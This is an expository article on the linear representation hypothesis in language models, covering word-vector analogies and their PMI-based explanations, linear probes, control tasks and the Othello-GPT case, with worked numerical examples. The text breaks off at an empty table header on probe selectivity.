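# Word Analogies, Linear Probes and Steering Vectors: Three Meanings of Linear Representation in Language Models

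## What "linear representation" means and which vectors it concerns

A language model takes a text and computes, for every word in its vocabulary, the probability that the word comes next. To do this, it uses vectors, which are lists of numbers, usually several thousand numbers long. The linear representation hypothesis is that these vectors represent each concept, such as male or female, French or English, or true or false, as a direction. The hypothesis appeals to researchers because, if it is right, they can detect a concept by measuring how far a vector extends in the concept's direction, and can change the concept by moving the vector in that direction.

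Researchers cite three kinds of test as evidence of linear representation. They check whether the differences between word vectors are parallel. They train a linear classifier to recognise a concept from the model's internal vectors. Or they add a vector to the internal ones while the model runs and see whether the output changes. In a short talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) remarked that nothing obvious connects the three in advance. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proved that they coincide under certain conditions. But Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found in three models that the direction that best detects a concept is not the one that best changes it. How far those two results conflict depends partly on which vectors each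 test uses, so it helps to follow one short text through a model first.

### From "Long live the" to "king"

Park and colleagues ran most of their experiments on LLaMA-2 7B, a model from 2023. Given the words "Long live the", the program first splits the text into tokens, the units it processes. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer one is split into several, as when "princess" becomes "prin" and "cess". LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a starting vector of 4,096 numbers for each. A token such as "the" has the same starting vector in every text.

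These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token's vector at a time. Both blocks add their output to the existing vector. The hidden state of a token at a given layer is its starting vector plus everything the blocks have added up to and including that layer. For example, the vector for "the" starts out representing only that word, but some layers later its hidden state also depends on the "Long live" before it. There is one hidden state per token per layer, so a model with 32 layers produces 96 hidden states for three tokens.

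The model predicts the next word from only one of them, the hidden state of the last token after the last layer. This is the context vector, written λ. (Park and colleagues call it the "embedding", a word that other authors keep for the starting vectors.) For each token y that could come next, the model also holds an unembedding vector, written γ(y), which does not depend on the text. It scores each candidate by the dot product of λ and γ(y): multiply the first number of one by the first number of the other, the second by the second, and so on, then add up the results. A function named softmax turns the 32,000 scores into probabilities:

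P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

Here x is the text, and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The denominator is the same for all candidates, so papers usually shorten the formula to P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ·γ(y)).

Suppose a model has two dimensions and three words. Its λ is (2, 1), and its unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for "king", (0, 2) for "queen" and (−1, 0) for "banana". The dot products are 3, 2 and −2. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 0.1, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 73% for "king", 27% for "queen" and 0.5% for "banana". LLaMA-2 also ranks "king" first after "Long live the", followed by "King", "Queen" and "queen".

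### Some arithmetic on vectors

The dot product is one of five operations common in this literature. A few more numbers from the same invented model are enough to illustrate the other four.

Subtracting one vector from another, number by number, gives the step from the first to the second. The step from "king" to "queen" is (0, 2) − (1, 1) = (−1, 1). Researchers mostly compare two such steps by their cosine, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Whatever the lengths, the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If the step from "man" to "woman" were (−2, 1), its cosine with the step from "king" to "queen" would be 3/(√5 × √2), or about 0.95, so the two steps would be nearly parallel.

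The log-odds of one outcome against another are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the invented model, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are log(0.27/0.73), or about −1. Equal probabilities give log-odds of 0. Unlike probabilities, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they can rise or fall by the same amount with every step along a line.

Covariance measures whether two coordinates rise and fall together across a collection of vectors. It is the average product of the two coordinates' deviations from their own averages. For the two vectors (1, 2) and (3, 6), the coordinate averages are 2 and 4, the products of the deviations are 2 and 2, and the covariance is 2. The covariances for every pair of coordinates in LLaMA-2 would fill a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Covariance matters for classifiers because a direction along which examples of the same kind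 vary widely is a poor guide to which kind an example belongs to.

### Three notions of "linear"

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about the output that can vary while everything else stays fixed. For example, a text can change from English to French and keep its meaning, or change from being about a man to being about a woman and stay in English. Two words that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen", form a counterfactual pair. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change freely without the other. Sex and English-or-French are causally separable because every combination of the two has a word: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot change into French and Russian at the same time.

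Many researchers use a broader idea of a concept than this. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, for which Anthropic researchers found a direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The bridge has no counterpart as "king" has "queen". For concepts that do come in pairs, Park and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "linear".

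Under the subspace notion, a concept is linear if the differences between paired words all lie along one line. "Queen" minus "king" should be parallel to "woman" minus "man", and to the difference for every other pair that differs only in sex. Park and colleagues also require every male-to-female difference to point the same way along that line. In a real model the differences can only be roughly parallel, so in practice the test is whether they align with each other more closely than differences between random pairs of words do.

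The measurement notion concerns predicting a concept from a hidden state h. The concept French-or-English is linear in this sense if the log-odds of French equal w·h + b for some fixed vector w and number b. If this score is 2, the odds of French are about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Researchers usually look for w by training a linear classifier, called a probe, on hidden states.

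A probe often establishes something weaker than that. Lee and colleagues add a fourth notion, linear separability, which holds when some w and b make the score positive on all examples with the concept and not positive on the rest. A probe can classify every example correctly and still give badly wrong probabilities. Perfect accuracy therefore shows that a flat boundary separates the two groups, but not whether the log-odds increase linearly with the score.

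Under the intervention notion, a concept is linear if adding one fixed vector changes that concept without changing others. As Park and colleagues added more of their male-to-female vector to the context vector of "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. A vector that turned "king" into the French "reine" would not meet the definition, because it would change the language as well as the sex.

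### Which vectors each test touches

The first test does not always require input text. Its oldest form uses static word vectors from programs such as word2vec, which assign each word a single vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. In a language model, the nearest equivalent is the table of unembedding vectors, and a researcher can subtract rows of that table without running the model. Park and colleagues also define a version for context vectors, which replaces paired words with paired prompts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". This version requires running the model, and they note that prompts which differ in exactly one respect are hard to find.

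A probe needs hidden states and labels. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, gave three models questions with answers labelled true or false, took the last token's hidden state h at one layer slightly before the middle of the network, and computed directions w whose score w·h separates the true answers from the false ones. The vector w comes from outside the model and need not correspond to anything in it, and computing the score does not change the model's run. This is why Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. A successful probe shows that the concept can be decoded from the hidden state, which is a claim about formation. Probing alone cannot show whether later layers use that information to produce the output.

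The third test changes the hidden state while the model is running. Sadeghi and Becker replaced the hidden state h with h + a‖h‖w, where ‖h‖ is the length of h and a sets the strength of the change, and let the remaining layers run from there. In the smallest of their models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, more than half of the 32 layers came after the change. When Park and colleagues add a vector to the context vector, by contrast, only the softmax remains, so the effect on every word follows from the formula above. Both procedures are called steering, but the result of Sadeghi and Becker's depends on how a long series of non-linear blocks transforms the change, and no comparably simple formula gives it.

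Probe weights and steering vectors are both lists of numbers of the same length, which makes a further difference between them easy to miss. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that they behave differently when the coordinates change. Suppose someone doubles the first coordinate of every hidden state. A step of (1, 1) between two hidden states becomes (2, 1), but a probe with weights (1, 1) has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. The step and the probe no longer point the same way, although the hidden states still contain the same information. Calling them "the same direction" therefore requires choosing a way to measure angles, and none of the three notions supplies one.

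A model could hold concepts in a linear form that no linear probe can read, even without any change of coordinates. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore splits the hypothesis in two. Linear representation means that the hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each feature of the text, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present, so adding more of a feature's vector adds more of the feature. Linear accessibility means that, for each feature, the dot product of the hidden state with some probe vector recovers the feature's strength, up to a small error.

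The first can hold without the second. Suppose three features have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only one is present at a time. The hidden state is then enough to identify which feature is present. But a probe vector for the third feature would need a dot product of 0 with both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it would have to be (0, 0), which also has a dot product of 0 with (1, 1). Garg and colleagues prove that requiring linear decoding increases the number of dimensions needed. If at most k features are present in any one text, then for a fixed total number of features, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to k when any decoding method is allowed, and roughly with the square of k when decoding must be linear.

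### One phrase, many claims

Writers seldom specify which notion they mean by "the linear representation hypothesis". For their survey, Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the phrase and counted 612 papers up to December 2025. Three of these predate the present debate and concern other topics; the earliest, from 1976, is about how people picture numbers along a line. The survey traces the current use to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues on toy neural networks, which stated the hypothesis as the claim that networks represent features of the input as directions. Two papers used the phrase that year, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers that the survey classifies assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method, such as a probe or a steering vector, without testing it.

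Part of the looseness is in how many features are claimed to be linear. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak reading, on which "some or many" of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong one, on which "all (or the vast majority of)" them are. This distinction is separate from the three notions, which concern what it takes for a single concept to be linear. Lee and colleagues shorten Smith's wording to "some" and "all", which makes the strong reading easier to refute. Days of the week, which several language models arrange in a circle, are enough to refute "all" but are much weaker evidence against "the vast majority".

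Smith thought the weak reading was well supported and doubted the strong one. In later comments on his essay, he wrote that he should have been more confident that the strong reading is wrong, and that by the weak reading he had meant roughly that examples are often easy to find. Lee and colleagues object that such a modest claim can hardly be refuted, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not among the "some" it covers. They want each claim to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. In the results they collect, for example, the relation between a country and its capital is linear in the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, but the relation between a company and its chief executive is not.

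Researchers are most careless about where in the model a vector comes from. The derivation by Park and colleagues relies on the softmax formula, which applies only to the context vector, and they say that they do not address intermediate layers. Most probing and steering happens in those layers and, according to the survey, both tend to work best there. A paper that cites the theorem to justify a probe on a middle layer is relying on a result about a different vector. Lee and colleagues list as an open question why linear structure is clearer in the middle of a model than at the end, where the theory predicts it.

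## Word analogies: evidence from differences between word vectors

The oldest evidence for linear representation comes from word2vec, a much simpler program than a language model, which a group at Google published in 2013. It learns one vector per word from the words that occur near it in ordinary text. If we subtract the vector of "man" from the vector of "king" and add the vector of "woman", the nearest word, excluding those three, is "queen". If the result were exactly the vector of "queen", the four vectors would form a parallelogram, and the two pairs would satisfy the subspace notion. Real word vectors only approximate this shape, and the usual test can return "queen" even when the match is poor.

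### How word2vec learns

Word2vec trains on unlabelled text. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) described two versions. The continuous bag-of-words version (CBOW) predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the four words before it and the four after it. Skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from a single word, up to ten positions away in their experiments. When skip-gram reaches "king" in "the old king sat on his throne", training raises the probability of "old", "sat" and "throne" given "king". Over billions of words, two words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

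Skip-gram gives each word two vectors, w for when it is the centre word and c for when it is a neighbour. The probability of a neighbour is a softmax over dot products, p(c | w) ∝ exp(w·c). A language model applies the same formula to its context vector and unembedding vectors, but its context vector depends on a whole text rather than a single word.

Training with the softmax is slow because its sum runs over the entire vocabulary. A second paper from the same year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), replaced the softmax with an easier task called negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbours, the program draws k random words as false neighbours and learns to tell the real one from the false ones. It treats w·c as the log-odds that a pair is real, and training raises this number for real pairs and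 lowers it for false ones. Mikolov and colleagues found that k between 5 and 20 worked well on small collections of text and that 2 to 5 could be enough on large ones. They drew the false neighbours in proportion to each word's frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 10,000 times as common as another was drawn 1,000 times as often.

### The analogy test

To compare kinds of word vector, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 questions of the form "what is to *small* as *biggest* is to *big*?". Of these, 8,869 concern facts or meanings, such as capitals, currencies and family terms, and 10,675 concern grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. The program computes

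x = biggest − big + small

and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine with x, after removing the three words in the question from the list of candidates. Only the expected word counts as correct, so a synonym is an error.

The first four rows of the table below compare vectors of 640 numbers trained on the same 320 million words. Two sets come from older neural networks that predict the next word. The last row gives the best result in the paper, from vectors of 1,000 numbers trained on six billion words of news.

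| Source of the vectors | Meaning questions correct | Grammar questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| Feed-forward network | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |
| Skip-gram, larger | 66.1% | 65.1% |

Even 9% is far above chance, because each answer has tens of thousands of candidates. Accuracy also depended on the training method. On a billion words of news, Mikolov and colleagues got 61% overall with negative sampling at k = 15, and 47% with hierarchical softmax, another way to avoid computing the full sum.

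Given "copper" and "Cu", a smaller skip-gram model correctly matched "zinc" with "Zn" and "gold" with "Au", but it matched "uranium" with "plutonium". Given "Japan" and "sushi", it chose "tapas" for France. Both wrong answers were roughly the right kind of word from the right area of meaning, as one would expect if the model's choices depended largely on nearness to the question words. Mikolov and colleagues also found that averaging the differences from ten example pairs, instead of using one pair, raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, so a single pair evidently gives a noisy estimate of the direction.

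The number of questions overstates the amount of evidence because many questions reuse the same word pairs. For example, the test matches 68 American cities with their states and combines these pairs into about 2,500 questions. Each pair appears in more than 70 questions on average, so one city with an unusual vector can cause dozens of errors.

### Why subtraction can work

Word2vec never sees an analogy during training, so the parallelogram needs an explanation. It starts from negative sampling. If w·c is the log-odds that a pair is real, its best value is the logarithm of the number of real pairs (w, c) per false one. Real pairs occur with probability p(w, c). If the program draws false neighbours in proportion to their frequency, false pairs occur in the proportion k·p(w)·p(c). At the optimum, then,

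w·c = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is 0 if they occur together as often as expected by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. Levy and Goldberg proved this identity in 2014, and most later theories of word analogies build on it. In practice it holds only approximately, because a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce every entry in a table with hundreds of thousands of rows and columns.

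Now subtract the equation for "man" from the equation for "king". Both contain log k and p(c), which cancel, and p(w, c)/p(w) is the probability of finding c near w. What remains is

(king − man)·c ≈ log [p(c | king) / p(c | man)]

Drawing false neighbours in proportion to word frequency raised to the 3/4 power does not affect this result, because it changes only a term that depends on c alone, which also cancels. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "man" therefore records how much more often each context word occurs near "king" than near "man".

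Here are two context words with invented frequencies, counted per million neighbours:

| Context word | Near "king" | Near "man" | Log of ratio | Near "queen" | Near "woman" | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| throne | 800 | 10 | 4.4 | 400 | 5 | 4.4 |
| beard | 30 | 60 | −0.7 | 1 | 2 | −0.7 |

"Beard" is half as common near "king" as near "man", and half as common near "queen" as near "woman", though it is much rarer near the two female words. The differences between the word vectors depend only on such ratios. Suppose the space has two dimensions, where "throne" has the context vector (1, 0) and "beard" has (0, 1). Then king − man and queen − woman are both (4.4, −0.7), so the four words form a parallelogram.

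A third context word can make the two differences unequal. If "bee" occurs 10 times per million near each of "king", "man" and "woman", but 200 times near "queen" because of queen bees, the logarithm of the frequency ratio is 0 for "king" to "man" and 3.0 for "queen" to "woman". No single vector can have a dot product of both 0 and 3.0 with the context vector of "bee", so the two differences cannot be equal.

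*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved the general statement. The proof assumes that the identity for w·c holds exactly and that the context vectors span the space, meaning that no direction is at right angles to all of them. Under these assumptions, king − man equals queen − woman if and only if the two ratios are equal for every context word. Pennington, Socher and Manning had conjectured this in 2014, when they introduced GloVe, which fits word vectors directly to counts of how often words occur together.

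### Conditions on the word pairs

The ratio condition is hard to check because it covers the whole vocabulary. Ethayarajh and colleagues looked for a condition that involves only the words in the analogy. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words as PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y), and show that, under some further assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as this quantity rises. The four word vectors in an exact analogy form a parallelogram, whose opposite sides have equal lengths, so "king" and "queen" must have the same shifted PMI as "man" and "woman". Likewise, "king" and "man" must have the same shifted PMI as "queen" and "woman".

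However, a four-sided figure with equal opposite sides is not always a parallelogram. Folding a paper parallelogram along its diagonal preserves the lengths of its sides, but opposite sides are no longer parallel. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, criticised the first version of the proof for this gap. The current version also requires the four words to lie in one plane, but an exception remains. The steps from (−2, 0) to (1, 1) and from (−1, 1) to (2, 0) are (3, 1) and (3, −1). They have equal lengths, as do the other two sides of the figure, but they are not parallel. The conditions are therefore necessary for an exact analogy but not quite sufficient.

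Another assumption, that each word's context vector is a positive multiple of its word vector, is doubtful for a different reason. Allen and Hospedales point out that if the two vectors were equal, the table of PMI values would have to be positive semi-definite, which it is not for typical collections of text. The same objection applies to a positive multiple. The proof of the ratio condition does not use this assumption, so the objection does not affect it.

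Ethayarajh and colleagues then measured the shifted PMI of word pairs in Wikipedia and tested skip-gram vectors on 14 relations. Five of them show the range:

| Relation | Median times a pair occurs together | Variance of shifted PMI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of common countries | 3,436.5 | 0.3 | 95.4% |
| Comparatives ("great", "greater") | 194.5 | 1.2 | 87.2% |
| Cities in states | 4,483 | 3.0 | 74.4% |
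| Adjective to adverb | 46 | 2.0 | 50.0% |
| Currencies | 19 | 4.0 | 9.2% |

Across all 14 relations, accuracy and the variance of the shifted PMI had a correlation of −0.70. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies that the more a relation's word pairs vary in shifted PMI, the less closely their vector differences can match. How often the paired words occur together does not by itself explain the pattern, since city-state pairs co-occur more often than any other kind in the table but have lower accuracy than comparatives. The predicted link between shifted PMI and distance was weaker, with a correlation of about 0.5.

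An analogy that makes sense to a person can therefore fail because of how the words appear in a particular collection of text. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example "open is to closed as high is to low". All four words have several senses, and the statistics mix these senses.

### Error terms

Allen and Hospedales approached the same problem without requiring an exact fit. In their account, "man is to king as woman is to queen" means that the combination of "man" and "queen" can stand in for the combination of "woman" and "king": context words occur with nearly the same probabilities around either pair. They then write the PMI values of "queen" as those of "king", minus those of "man", plus those of "woman", plus explicit errors. For a context word c,

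PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + ρ(c) + σ(c) − τ

The paraphrase error ρ(c) is the logarithm of p(c | queen, man) / p(c | woman, king). It is 0 if c is equally likely to appear near either pair of words. The other two terms arise because words do not occur independently. If "woman" and "king" occur together three times as often as they would by chance, and "queen" and "man" twice as often, then τ is log(3/2), or about 0.4, for every context word. σ(c) is the same quantity computed only from the places in the text where c is nearby.

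Error terms can make any equation balance, so this one is useful because it shows when those terms are small. In an analogy, σ and τ are each a quantity for one pair of words minus the same quantity for the other pair, so they shrink when the words in each pair are dependent on each other to a similar degree. The constant log k also cancels, because each side of the analogy has two words. When a single word paraphrases two others, as "king" might paraphrase "man" and "royal", nothing offsets these errors, so the arithmetic should be less reliable.

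Allen and Hospedales assume that compressing the table of PMI values into word vectors roughly preserves addition. They prove this for one simple compression method, but not for word2vec. Ethayarajh and colleagues criticize the paper for giving no systematic evidence that its paraphrase relations hold in practice.

### Why text has such regular ratios

These proofs all assume a regularity in the text and derive a regularity in the vectors. They don't explain why thousands of context words should each have the same ratio of probabilities of appearing near "king" and near "man" as near "queen" and near "woman". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose that each word is a set of attributes, such as male or female and royal or common, and that each attribute independently affects which other words appear nearby.

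Suppose that two words of the same sex occur together 1.5 times as often as they otherwise would, and two words of different sexes 0.5 times as often. Suppose also that the rate is multiplied by 1.8 if both words are royal or neither is, and by 0.2 if only one is. Then "king" occurs near "princess" at 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 times the chance rate, and "man" at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 times. For "queen" and "woman", the rates are 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 and 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Both ratios are 9 because the factor for sex cancels. In such a language, the ratio condition holds exactly for every context word.

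Taking logarithms turns the products of factors into sums, so each attribute contributes separately to PMI. Korchinski and colleagues prove that with d two-valued attributes the PMI table has rank at most d + 1, so a few numbers per word are enough to reproduce it. In the resulting vectors, changing a given attribute always adds the same vector, and analogies are exact however strong the attributes are. Without the logarithm, combinations of attributes add their own patterns to the table, and analogies can get worse as the vectors get longer. The group also computed word vectors from Wikipedia counts, and these behaved as the model predicts. The logarithmic table gave more accurate analogies than the raw one, and its accuracy levelled off as the vectors grew longer. Karkada, Simon and colleagues had found earlier in 2025 that the strongest patterns in the raw table separate different aspects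 of meaning.

No real language has a word for every combination of attributes, so Korchinski and colleagues simulated a language with 12 attributes and kept a random 15% of its words, which removed more than 97% of the co-occurrence table. They also added noise. Analogies were still highly accurate once the word vectors had at least 12 dimensions.

More surprisingly, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos reported in 2020 that analogies still work after deleting every sentence in which the two words of a pair occur together, such as "king" with "queen" or "man" with "woman". The attribute model explains why. With 8 attributes, there are 256 words and 65,536 entries in the table, of which only 256 belong to pairs that differ in sex alone. All the other entries still reflect the difference between male and female. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion on their Wikipedia table and lost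 little accuracy.

The deletion result seems to conflict with the condition on shifted PMI, which depends on how often the two words of a pair occur together. If word vectors reproduced the table exactly, deleting those entries would break the parallelogram. But real vectors have far fewer dimensions than the table has columns, so they smooth over a few odd entries. This also suggests another explanation for the 9.2% for currencies, which Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute to countries and their currencies rarely occurring together. The names of many currencies are probably rare altogether, which would leave too few neighbouring words of any kind to learn from.

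The attribute model is a drastic simplification, as its inventors acknowledge. Words such as "bank" have several unrelated meanings, and some attributes apply only to words that already have others. Still, the model gives the best available reason to expect parallel differences between word vectors. It predicts them for relations that change the probabilities of nearby words by the same factors, whichever word the relation is applied to.

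### How much a correct answer proves

Analogy scores depend heavily on which relations the test contains. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe vectors reached 75% on one set of analogies but under 30% on a larger one, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016. A high score on capital cities and plurals is good evidence about those relations, but it does not support a general claim that word vectors encode relations as directions.

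There is also a flaw in the scoring. Take four invented vectors: "man" is (5, 1), "woman" is (5, 0), "king" is (1, 6) and "queen" is (2, 6). The step from "man" to "woman" is (0, −1) and the step from "king" to "queen" is (1, 0). They are at right angles, so nothing about them is parallel. Now run the test:

king − man + woman = (1, 5)

The nearest vector is "king", with a cosine of 0.9995, but the test excludes it because it is in the question. The next nearest is "queen", at 0.992, which the test counts as correct. "Queen" is also the nearest neighbour of "king", so a program that ignored "man" and "woman" would have given the same answer.

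This can happen whenever the step is short compared with the distances between unrelated words. Plurals are an obvious risk, since the nearest neighbour of a singular noun may well be its own plural. A fair test should report how often the nearest neighbour of the third word is already the right answer, and how often the sum lands closer to the right answer than to any word in the question. The accuracies from 2013 do not separate the effect of adding the step from the effect of excluding the question words. Korchinski and colleagues define accuracy over the whole vocabulary, including the question words, so the perfect scores in their simulated language do not depend on the exclusion.

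Measuring the angles between the differences tests the subspace notion more directly than guessing does. Shuffling the pairs, so that "king" goes with "woman" and "man" with "actress", gives a baseline for the cosines. In the example above, the cosine between the two differences is 0, so the pairs clearly fail this test. Park and colleagues later made a similar comparison, with random word pairs, on a language model's unembedding vectors.

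### Rotations

Accurate predictions do not prove that a relation is a fixed step. *Rotate King to get Queen* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared three ways of turning the first word of a pair into the second: adding a vector, applying an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), and applying a general linear map. A rotation's step depends on where the word starts, so the steps are generally not parallel. With GloVe vectors and the 14 relations from 2013, average accuracy was 78.2% for added vectors, 76.1% for rotations and 79.8% for general linear maps.

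The similarity of these numbers is less surprising given how Ethayarajh found the maps. There were too few word pairs to fit a large matrix directly, so he averaged the differences between the two word vectors in each pair, added this average to the vectors of 2,000 random words, and looked for the rotation that best approximated the shift. The rotations were therefore fitted to a translation, which a rotation can approximate well. For example, rotating the points (10, 1) and (10, −1) about the origin by 0.1 radians moves them by (−0.15, 0.99) and (0.05, 1.00), which are nearly the same. The experiment is good evidence that analogy accuracy cannot be used to distinguish rotations from translations, but much weaker evidence that any relation is a rotation.

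The averages also combine relations with very different results. For cities and states, the added vector scored 92.6% and the rotation 52.9%, while for plural verbs the rotation scored 90% and the added vector 80%. All three methods used the same word pairs to estimate the relation and to test it, so their scores are probably all too high.

### A pattern in the counts

Word2vec's training takes the dot product of one word vector with one context vector at a time, and researchers compute king − man + woman only afterwards. The vectors do not have to come from a neural network. Levy and Goldberg found in 2014 that analogies also work on the raw columns of the PMI table, and Allen and Hospedales prove their result for those columns first. Korchinski and colleagues got their vectors by factorising a table of counts.

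Parallel differences thus reflect a regularity in how people use words, and any method that compresses the counts well can reproduce them. If the differences for many pairs align, and align better than those of shuffled pairs, the vectors have a consistent direction for that relation, which is linear representation in the subspace sense. But a table of counts can show the same pattern, and it has no later stage that could read the direction or act on it. Finding the pattern in a language model's word vectors is therefore no evidence that the model does either.

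Ethayarajh suggested that a single attention head, one of the units that make up an attention block, could represent many word relations because it applies a linear map. He tested only static vectors, so his results don't show whether attention heads in language models do this. Finding out requires working with a model's hidden states.

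## Probes: evidence from classifiers trained on hidden states

Researchers mostly study hidden states with probes because prompts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find. In an early example from 2017, which Lee and colleagues cite, Alain and Bengio trained a linear classifier, or probe, on each layer of a network to compare how much of the relevant information it could extract from each.

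### Training and testing a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model distinguishes French from English at layer 15. We collect 1,000 texts and label the French ones 1 and the English ones 0. For each text, we record the hidden state h of the last token at that layer. We then fit a logistic regression to 700 of the texts. It models the log-odds that a text is French as w·h + b, and we choose the vector w and the number b that make the correct labels most probable. We keep the other 300 texts for testing, because success on the training texts proves very little. If h has 4,096 dimensions, a plane can almost always separate 700 points, even if we assign the labels at random. Once the plane separates them, doubling w and b makes every correct label more probable, so the weights would grow without limit. Researchers prevent this with a penalty on the squared length of w.

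The held-out texts share the quirks of the collection. If all the French texts are news reports and all the English ones are novels, a probe that detects news will pass the test, so it is worth also testing on other kinds of text. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained a probe to read the result of a simple comparison, such as whether one queue was longer than another, and tested it on prompt templates unseen in training. In the later layers, its AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the new templates required the same kind of comparison, so the test was fairly easy.

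### Separation is not proportion

The measurement notion requires the log-odds to rise in proportion to distance along w, so a plane that separates two groups does not establish it. Suppose a probe gives three groups of texts scores of 1, 2 and 3, and so predicts that 73%, 88% and 95% of the texts in them are French. If the actual shares are 75%, 76% and 100%, the probe has ranked the groups correctly and put each on the right side of the plane, but the log-odds do not rise in proportion to the score.

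Neither accuracy nor AUROC can detect this failure. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so cubing every score would leave it unchanged, even though the log-odds cannot be proportional to both a score and its cube. The direct test is to group held-out texts by score and compare the predicted share of French texts in each group with the actual share. Probing papers usually report accuracy or AUROC, so their results support linear separability but do not test the stronger claim.

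The stronger claim hardly makes sense for some labels, such as whether a text is French, because the text leaves no uncertainty about the label. If a plane separates the two groups completely, the true log-odds are infinite on both sides, and the slope the probe finds depends on the size of the regularization penalty. Park and colleagues avoid this problem because their definition concerns the next word, which remains uncertain.

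### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

Whether a linear probe succeeds also depends on how the researcher defines the concept. A well-known case is Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained for *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. Trained only on lists of moves, the network learned to predict legal next moves. A non-linear probe could recover from the hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe did poorly, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

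In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but changed the labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game would give 61.8% accuracy.

| Probe | Labels | Earliest layer | Best layer |
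|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Even the 75% accuracy probably depends little on detecting colour. About 47% of the squares are empty, averaged over a full game, and Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could distinguish empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would score about 73%.

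Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white, but the conversion is not linear. Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black when m and t are equal, so the black cases (m, t) are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each pair occupies opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate the black cases from the white ones. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by multiplying m by t.

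The relative labels suit the task better because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own. A researcher who pictures the board in black and white, as people do, will wrongly conclude that the network does not represent it linearly. Nanda and colleagues compare this to a network that stores the squared distance between two bodies, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation. That network represents squared distance linearly and distance non-linearly, and the researcher chooses which to call the concept.

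### Labels that a probe can memorise

A probe has its own weights, so its accuracy may partly reflect what it learned in training. If a hidden state preserved everything in the text, a sufficiently powerful classifier could learn any task from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using the vectors of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then trained probes on a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a fixed, randomly chosen tag, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

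| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
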